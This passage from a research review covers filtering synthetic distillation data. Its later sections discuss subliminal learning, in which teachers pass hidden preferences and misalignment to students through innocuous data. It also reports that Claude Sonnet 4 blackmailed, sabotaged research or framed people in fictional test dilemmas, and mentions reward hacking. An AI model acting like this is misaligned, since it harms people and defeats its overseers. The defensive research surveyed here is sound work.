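This lets a developer filter questions severely and still end up with a large dataset. Guha and colleagues used it to build a final set of 1.2 million examples (850,000 in math, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science), although they also had to increase the number of math questions they filtered from one million to three million. More data still helped on the harder tests. A student model trained on 100,000 of these examples scored 41.0 on AIME 2025, and one trained on all of them scored 53.3. On the easier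 MATH500, the scores were 89.0 and 90.0.

### Removing bad answers

To test answer filters, Guha and colleagues had the teacher write 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and drew 31,600 examples from those that passed. They compared each result with an equal-size baseline of 31,600 answers drawn at random from the same pool and a whole-pool baseline of all 63,200, which gives the student twice as much training data.

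Two of the filters check correctness. One uses a GPT model to verify each answer. The other, called majority consensus, keeps an answer if it agrees with the teacher's most common answer to that question. The remaining filters are based on language, length or style. One of these uses fastText, a fast classifier that works from the words in a text. For code, Guha and colleagues trained it to separate DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's.

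| Answers kept | Examples | Math | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Verified by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| Majority consensus | 31,600 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Chosen by fastText | 31,600 | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Shortest | 31,600 | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest | 31,600 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
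| English only | 31,600 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
| No long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |

No filter clearly beat keeping all the data. The fastText filter came closest, leading by 0.1 on code. Guha and colleagues therefore dropped this filtering step from their recipe.

The equal-size results vary more by domain. In math, the random half beat every filter. In science, both correctness checks did worse than the random half. In code, almost every filter beat the random half, and fastText beat it by 2.5 points. That is a real gain by the definition used so far, but it is only about as large as the 2.4 points the student lost by training on half the data.

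However, the code result may be a fluke caused by one weak random sample. Keeping the shortest answers beat the random half by 2.2 points, and keeping the longest beat it by 1.2. A random half contains a mix of short and long answers, so it's hard to see why both rules should beat it. A few more random samples would have shown whether this one was unusually weak.

In a separate check on code, Guha and colleagues started with 45,000 question-answer pairs, had GPT-4o-mini write a test for every answer that contained Python, and removed the Python answers that failed. They trained one student model on 16,000 of the remaining pairs and another on 16,000 unfiltered pairs drawn at random.

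| Training data | LiveCodeBench | CodeElo | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 36.0 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Random | 38.5 | 10.7 | 13.5 |

The random sample did better than the filtered set on all three coding benchmarks. The two sets are the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

The effect of filtering may depend on the student's size, though. Guha and colleagues trained students on an earlier dataset from the same project, with about 114,000 examples whose math and code answers had been checked automatically, and on an unverified version of it. The 7-billion-parameter student did better without verification (45.0 against 41.9), while the 32-billion-parameter one did better with it (64.5 against 62.1). Perhaps a small student mostly learns to reason at length, which it can also learn from wrong traces, while a larger one already reasons well enough for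 errors to matter. This is only a guess, since there was one comparison at each size.

### Choosing the teacher

The choice of teacher mattered more, and more consistently, than any answer filter. The table gives the average scores of students trained on each teacher's traces.

| Teacher | Math | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 42.3 | 35.9 |
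| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 29.0 | 21.7 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher in all three subjects, although DeepSeek-R1 outscores it on several of the benchmarks, including by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. The size of QwQ's lead as a teacher is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists DeepSeek-R1's code student at 38.0 instead of 42.3. Still, no filter helped as much as switching from Phi-4 to either of the other two teachers.

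The style of the traces may be one reason. Yu and colleagues' survey cites a study in which teachers that reason steadily toward an answer produced better students than teachers that explore many branches. If so, testing a teacher's own ability is a poor way to choose one.

### Successful and failed agent runs

A failed agent run may contain dozens of sensible actions before or after its mistake. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, studied how to train a model to work at a computer's command line. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write tasks, along with programs to test whether an attempt had succeeded, and then attempt the tasks itself. They trained Qwen3-8B on these synthetic runs. They also trained it on a second collection, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 worked at the command line on existing math, coding and software engineering problems that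 came without tests.

The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that people wrote and checked. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 2.5% of them.

| Collection | Runs kept | Number of runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tasks | all | 264,207 | 12.4 |
| Synthetic tasks | finished | 104,603 | 6.7 |
| Synthetic tasks | passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1 |
| Existing problems | all | 226,313 | 9.7 |
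| Existing problems | finished | 196,940 | 8.1 |

Training only on successful runs cut the score by more than half, a gap of about six or seven of the 89 tasks. Pi and colleagues give an uncertainty of a little over two points for each score. They suggest that strict filtering throws away too much data, and that failed runs teach a model to recognize and recover from errors.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include training on a random 83,448 runs. The results on the existing problems fit the first explanation, since the filter removed only 13% of those runs and made no significant difference. But training on fewer runs doesn't always lower the score. DeepSeek-V3.2 had written the synthetic tasks in two ways. Training on only the 139,841 runs from tasks built from a list of command-line skills scored 12.4, as high as training on the full set, while the 124,366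 runs from tasks adapted from existing questions scored 6.2. If the success filter mostly kept runs from the adapted tasks, that could explain much of the drop.

Faulty tests are another possible explanation. Pi and colleagues did not generate reference solutions, because correct ones are too hard to produce without human checking, so they had no known correct answer to check each test against. Some runs may have been correct but marked as failed because the test was wrong.

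This result differs from CLI-Universe, where successful runs alone beat the full set. CLI-Universe's filter kept 60% of runs, whereas the success filter here kept 32%. Neither study included a random sample the same size as its filtered set, so it is unclear whether the results conflict on filtering or only on how much data a student needs.

### Wrong labels are worse than wrong attempts

A filter did help in a September 2026 study, but it removed faulty tasks, not failed attempts. In *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) generated tasks that require a chain of calls to Korean government data services, such as finding a company's registration code and then using it to look up the company's filings. Some tasks were malformed, and others had outdated reference answers because the live services had changed.

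With these tasks removed from the training data, Qwen3.5-4B solved 30.9% of 145 test tasks on one attempt, up from 24.2%, a gain of about ten tasks. It solved 17.6% before any training.

Kim and colleagues trained this model with reinforcement learning, not instruction tuning. The model attempts each task several times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the outcome matches the label and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A stale label gives every correct attempt a 0 and may reward a wrong one. A wrong label therefore affects every attempt at the task, whereas a wrong answer in instruction tuning is one bad demonstration.

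Kim and colleagues also tuned the same model on runs that a much larger Qwen model had produced for the filtered tasks, and the tuned model solved 27.2%. Their result is good evidence for checking labels that set a reward, but weaker evidence for checking demonstrations, because they did not instruction-tune a version without the filter.

### Why removing wrong answers helps so little

A strict filter shrinks the dataset, which may cancel the benefit of cleaner answers. This could explain the command-line result, but not the experiment with GPT-4o-mini's tests. It also can't explain OpenThoughts, where the filters for math answers did worse than a random sample of the same size.

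Filters for correctness also favor easy questions, since a teacher gets more of those right. Programs can't check the answers to some valuable questions, such as proofs. When Guha and colleagues removed the proof questions from the earlier dataset, the student's average fell from 41.9 to 39.4. A stricter program for matching final answers cut that dataset from 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the student's score on MATH500 fell from 89.0 to 82.2, though the smaller size may explain some of that drop.

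This explanation is weaker for the main answer-filtering experiment. There, the teacher answered each question 16 times, so a filter could drop the bad answers and keep the question. Hard questions would still lose more of their answers, but few would disappear. Even so, neither correctness check beat random selection in math or science.

The checkers may also make too many mistakes. A GPT model that verifies competition mathematics, or writes tests for code it hasn't solved, will reject some correct answers and pass some wrong ones. When most answers are already right, most of what this kind of filter removes is good data, as the earlier calculation with a 5% error rate showed.

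A wrong answer may do little harm because most of the trace behind it is still useful. Kopiczko and colleagues found that traces with wrong answers trained a student model about as well as traces with right ones. Yu and colleagues cite further evidence from two studies. In one, disrupting the structure of reasoning traces hurt the student more than corrupting their content did. In the other, removing repetitive steps helped, but keeping mistaken steps may have taught the student to check its work and backtrack.

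The length of the traces may matter more than whether every step is right. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 OpenThoughts examples, whose traces average about 11,600 tokens, and removed every trace longer than 8,192 tokens. The student's average over four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 42.3. When they instead deleted phrases like "but wait", along with the second thoughts they introduce, the traces shrank to about 330 tokens and the average fell to 26.3. The student seems to need examples of long reasoning that reconsiders earlier steps, which a filter favoring neat, direct solutions would remove.

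But a student doesn't need every part of a long trace. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut out the middle of each trace, removing about a fifth of the tokens. Qwen3-8B averaged 67.5 on three math and science tests after training on 100,000 OpenThoughts examples cut this way, compared with 65.8 after training on complete traces. Keeping only the beginnings gave 62.2, and keeping only the endings gave 59.9. Mistakes in the middle of a trace may therefore not matter much either, but this is an inference, since Hwang and colleagues didn't test wrong traces.

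Training on enough wrong reasoning can harm a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (November 2026) planted errors, such as a wrong operator or a skipped step, in the worked solutions to GSM8K's school math problems and carried each error through to the end of the solution. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, solved 43.6% of the test problems after training on the correct solutions, and an average of 13.8% after training on sets in which every solution was corrupt.

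Errors in the first step did more damage than errors in the last. Correct working with a wrong final answer was the most harmful combination, and wrong working with the right final answer was the least harmful. These conditions are much harsher than those in OpenThoughts. GSM8K's solutions are only a few lines long, so one planted error affects much of the text, and in the worst sets every example is wrong. DeepSeek-R1's traces run to thousands of tokens, and a wrong one may still include plenty of sound reasoning.

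### When reinforcement learning comes next

Misra and colleagues then trained these models further with reinforcement learning, and the differences almost vanished. They had tuned each model on one of 361 training sets, which varied in the type of error, its position, whether the working or the final answer was wrong, and the share of corrupt examples. In the second stage, they rewarded the models for correct answers to the original problems. The models then solved about 60% of the test problems within two attempts, the limit used for all the paper's scores. For each share of errors, the average score was within half a point of the score of the model first tuned on correct solutions.

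Accuracy after instruction tuning was therefore almost uncorrelated with accuracy after reinforcement learning. The correlation across the 361 models was −0.06 for two attempts and close to zero for other numbers of attempts. The worst model was 43.6 points behind the clean one after instruction tuning and 1.8 points behind after reinforcement learning. The correlation was low partly because reinforcement learning left little difference between the models to predict.

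Much simpler data did even better. Misra and colleagues made three-line examples that each add two numbers, some with the wrong sum, such as 655 plus 115 equals 26. Tuning the model on just eight of the wrong examples before reinforcement learning gave 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% for no instruction tuning.

Misra and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest. Their scoring program probably exaggerates the importance of form, since it accepts an answer only in exactly the right format. The model that skipped instruction tuning formatted its solutions poorly, so some of its 65% failure rate may come from formatting rather than arithmetic.

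These results suggest that developers may not need to filter synthetic traces strictly for correct steps if reinforcement learning follows, but the evidence is narrow. The experiments used one model with a billion parameters and one set of school math problems, and people, not a language model, wrote the solutions that were then corrupted. The reinforcement learning stage used the same kind of problem as the tuning data, with correct answers to set the reward. Developers who train on essays or open-ended advice have no such answers, so errors from the tuning stage may remain.

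Yu and colleagues report a similar pattern in other work, where the model that scores best after instruction tuning is often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning. They also cite a study of models that handle images, in which instruction tuning before reinforcement learning helped mainly weak models and could harm strong ones. OpenThoughts ended each student's training with instruction tuning, so its rankings of questions, filters and teachers may not hold for a model that goes on to reinforcement learning.

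## Can a filter remove unwanted traits that a teacher model passes on?

Nearly all the filters described so far aim to make the student more helpful or more accurate. But a teacher can also pass on preferences, biases and a tendency to misbehave, even through pairs whose responses are correct, clear and on topic. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers generated by a model that liked owls. They called this subliminal learning.

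### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduce the experiment with open models. The teacher gets a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. It then continues random number sequences with up to ten more numbers between 0 and 999. Each teacher writes 30,000 continuations, and a program rejects any that contain anything but correctly formatted numbers. The student starts from the same model, without the system prompt, and trains on 10,000 of the continuations that pass. A control student trains on numbers from the same model with no animal in its prompt. Finally, the researchers ask both students for their favorite animal.

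The effect varies widely. In an extreme case, from a version with politicians, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did.

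A classifier trained to distinguish the prompted teacher's number sequences from the control's did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1). A judge model would have no reason to mark down any of these pairs, since each is a valid answer to a request for more numbers.

### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe this theorem in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

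A simplified version shows why the content of the data doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small shift $\delta$, and $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A training step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \delta$, and the overlap between this change and the teacher's shift is

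$$\langle \delta, \; \eta J^\top J \delta \rangle = \eta \, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's shift, whatever the prompts are about. If the student comes from a different base model, $\delta$ is not a direction in its weights, so the argument fails.

A teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt has the same weights, so the transfer of its traits needs a separate explanation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that, in theory, no other system prompt fits the teacher's data as well as the one that generated it. The paper also cites recent work where traits passed between different base models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Using a teacher from another model family therefore lowers the risk but doesn't remove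 it.

How much the student picks up depends heavily on how it is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA. With LoRA, the effect was strongest at middle values of the rank, which limits how complex a change the added weights can make. The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

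Training data can carry a teacher's trait even when a particular recipe doesn't transfer it to the student. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact, but Hu and colleagues recovered the trait from datasets that had no effect on the student. When they trained only the student's embedding matrix, or added meaningless tokens to its system prompt, models that had seemed immune picked up the trait. So a developer who trains one student and sees no change can't conclude that the data is free of the trait.

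Misalignment can spread in the same way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made a teacher misaligned by tuning it on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. They then used it to train a student from the same original model on harmless prompts, and the student became misaligned too. The transfer was stronger with on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own responses and the teacher only supplies the probability of each token. Filtering the teacher's text doesn't help with on-policy distillation, because the student never trains on that text.

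Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as on the data. They also cite a study of a production training pipeline in which removing the episodes of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) did not remove the misalignment that followed. They were able to restore alignment by distilling from an aligned teacher, or by tuning on aligned data from almost any of their twelve combinations of topic and task.

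### Screening data with persona vectors

In mid-2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed looking for a trait in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, instead of in the text. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as "evil". It averages the activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't, then subtracts one average from the other to get the persona vector, $v$.

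To screen a training pair, they compare its response $y$ with the response $y'$ that the model itself would give to the same instruction $x$:

$$\text{projection difference} = v^\top \left[ a(x, y) - a(x, y') \right]$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and a training response has activations (3, 2), so its projection is 3.4. If the model's own response has activations (1, 1), its projection is 1.4. The difference is 2.0, so training on the pair should push the model toward the trait. If the instruction asks for a villain's speech, the model's own response may already project at 3.2, and a training response at 3.4 then gives a difference of only 0.2. A judge that reads only the text could easily rank the second pair above the first.

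Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested the method independently in *Concept Influence*, using four datasets that were each half harmless and half flawed. The flaws were strange opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and math mistakes. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had an LLM judge grade how evil its answers were. The projection difference worked well for opinions and medical advice, which resemble the questions in the test. It was less reliable for math mistakes, where the link to evil is hard to see. A version that saves compute by leaving out the model's own response sometimes failed completely on the math data.

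Gradient-based methods were more robust but much slower. Scoring 1,000 examples took about 1,160 seconds with gradients, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the faster version.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the version that takes less compute on Oasst1, the conversations written by volunteers, with the pretrained Qwen2-7B as the student. Training on all the English conversations raised the MT-Bench score from 38 to 67 (out of 100) and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% ranked safest also raised the MT-Bench score to 67, but the evil score reached only 0.8. Any small sample might have kept the evil score somewhat lower, since less training on toxic text should do less harm.

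### Predicting what a dataset will do

Reading a dataset is a poor way to predict how training on it will affect a model's character. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked 17 frontier models whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a failing such as deception or sycophancy. When prompted directly, the models had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A system that combined an AI agent's report on the dataset with other signals, including how often each failing had emerged in earlier training runs, had an AUC of 0.80.

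The same signals helped a classifier find bad examples in a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and deliberately weak coding help. With these signals, the classifier caught examples that both it alone and OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data had missed.

The gain was less clear on UltraChat, a pool of synthetic dialogues. Chen, Lee and colleagues removed the flagged rows from a sample of 1,000 and tuned four models on the rest. On multiple-choice questions, misalignment increased less in all four models than it did with the unfiltered data, but the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of rows at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filter's advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error.

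Persona vectors and these forecasts both start from a list of traits to look for, but a developer may not know which traits a teacher is passing on. Hu and colleagues instead search for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. On number sequences, the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best earlier method.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights. They use one teacher to generate datasets for several tasks and tune a separate copy of the student on each. The trait should change the weights in much the same way in every copy, while skills should change them by different amounts, so they look for the direction of change that is most consistent across copies. Removing that direction from the weights suppressed animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B with almost no loss in performance on the tasks.

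Both methods work on whole datasets, so they can show that a teacher's output carries a trait but not which pairs to drop. In number sequences, the trait may not come from any particular pairs. Gradients might eventually allow a finer search. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, induced traits by adding a vector to the teacher's activations and found that the gradients of the resulting data correlated with that vector.

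### Removing bad text or adding good text

If filtering can't remove a trait, adding examples of the opposite trait may work better. The clearest comparison concerns pretraining data, so its results may not carry over to instruction-response pairs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only what the text contained about AI. For one model, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or that described other intelligent non-human characters negatively, about 9% of the corpus, and replaced them with other documents from the same corpus to keep the size constant. For another, they left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well.

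They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model and 9% for the model trained with added documents. Those documents described scenarios like the ones in the test, but on questions from sources that no document covered, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%, in the same order. A model trained with added documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, but after further training it misbehaved less than the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

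Combining filtering with added documents worked barely better than adding documents alone. The table gives each model's rate of misaligned choices after instruction tuning and preference training.

| Pretraining text | Instructions for answering only | Also told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Ordinary, good examples added | 13.2% | 9.3% |
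| Filtered, good examples added | 15.6% | 7.3% |

With good examples in the training data, filtering made the rate 2.4 points worse in one column and 2 points better in the other. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has never read about AI misbehavior doesn't learn to recognize and reject it. But their tests offer only two options per question, and they trained each model once.

### Why good behavior wasn't enough

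Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4, which in tests with fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach its goal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then used an LLM judge to keep only responses in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these examples lowered the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses by their scores from Anthropic's reward model worked even worse, possibly because the reward model was a poor guide to good behavior in such situations.

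The researchers improved the responses by generating them with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, but in the new one it explained its ethical reasoning more often. Training on the new data lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of it lowered the rate to about 1%.

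Only 3 million tokens of "difficult advice" gave the same improvement as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant advises them. The most important step in making the advice data was a final rewrite, in which Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%.

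The advice data also generalized better. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A model can learn from such data to behave well in one kind of situation without learning why it should. Explanations give it reasons that apply elsewhere, which Kutasov and colleagues think is why the advice worked.

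Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters also helped, although they don't resemble the test. In another experiment, the two together lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they don't fully understand why some of these methods work.

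### What a filter for character has to measure

A helpfulness score grades a response but doesn't measure how training on it changes a model's character, including its behavior in unrelated situations. That change depends on the model. Training on the same list of numbers can give Qwen a favorite animal and leave Ministral unaffected. The projection difference measures part of this change because it subtracts what the model would have written anyway, but it covers only traits that someone has named.

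The most direct check is to train a trial student on the data and compare it with a student trained on answers to the same prompts from a teacher without the suspected trait. This comparison separates the teacher's effect from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The trial should use the same training method and system prompt as the final model, because a mismatch can hide a trait, and it should test behavior far from the training data.

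If the trial student has picked up an unwanted trait, switching to a better teacher is probably a safer remedy than stricter filtering. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4 to write their advice data because Opus was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove.
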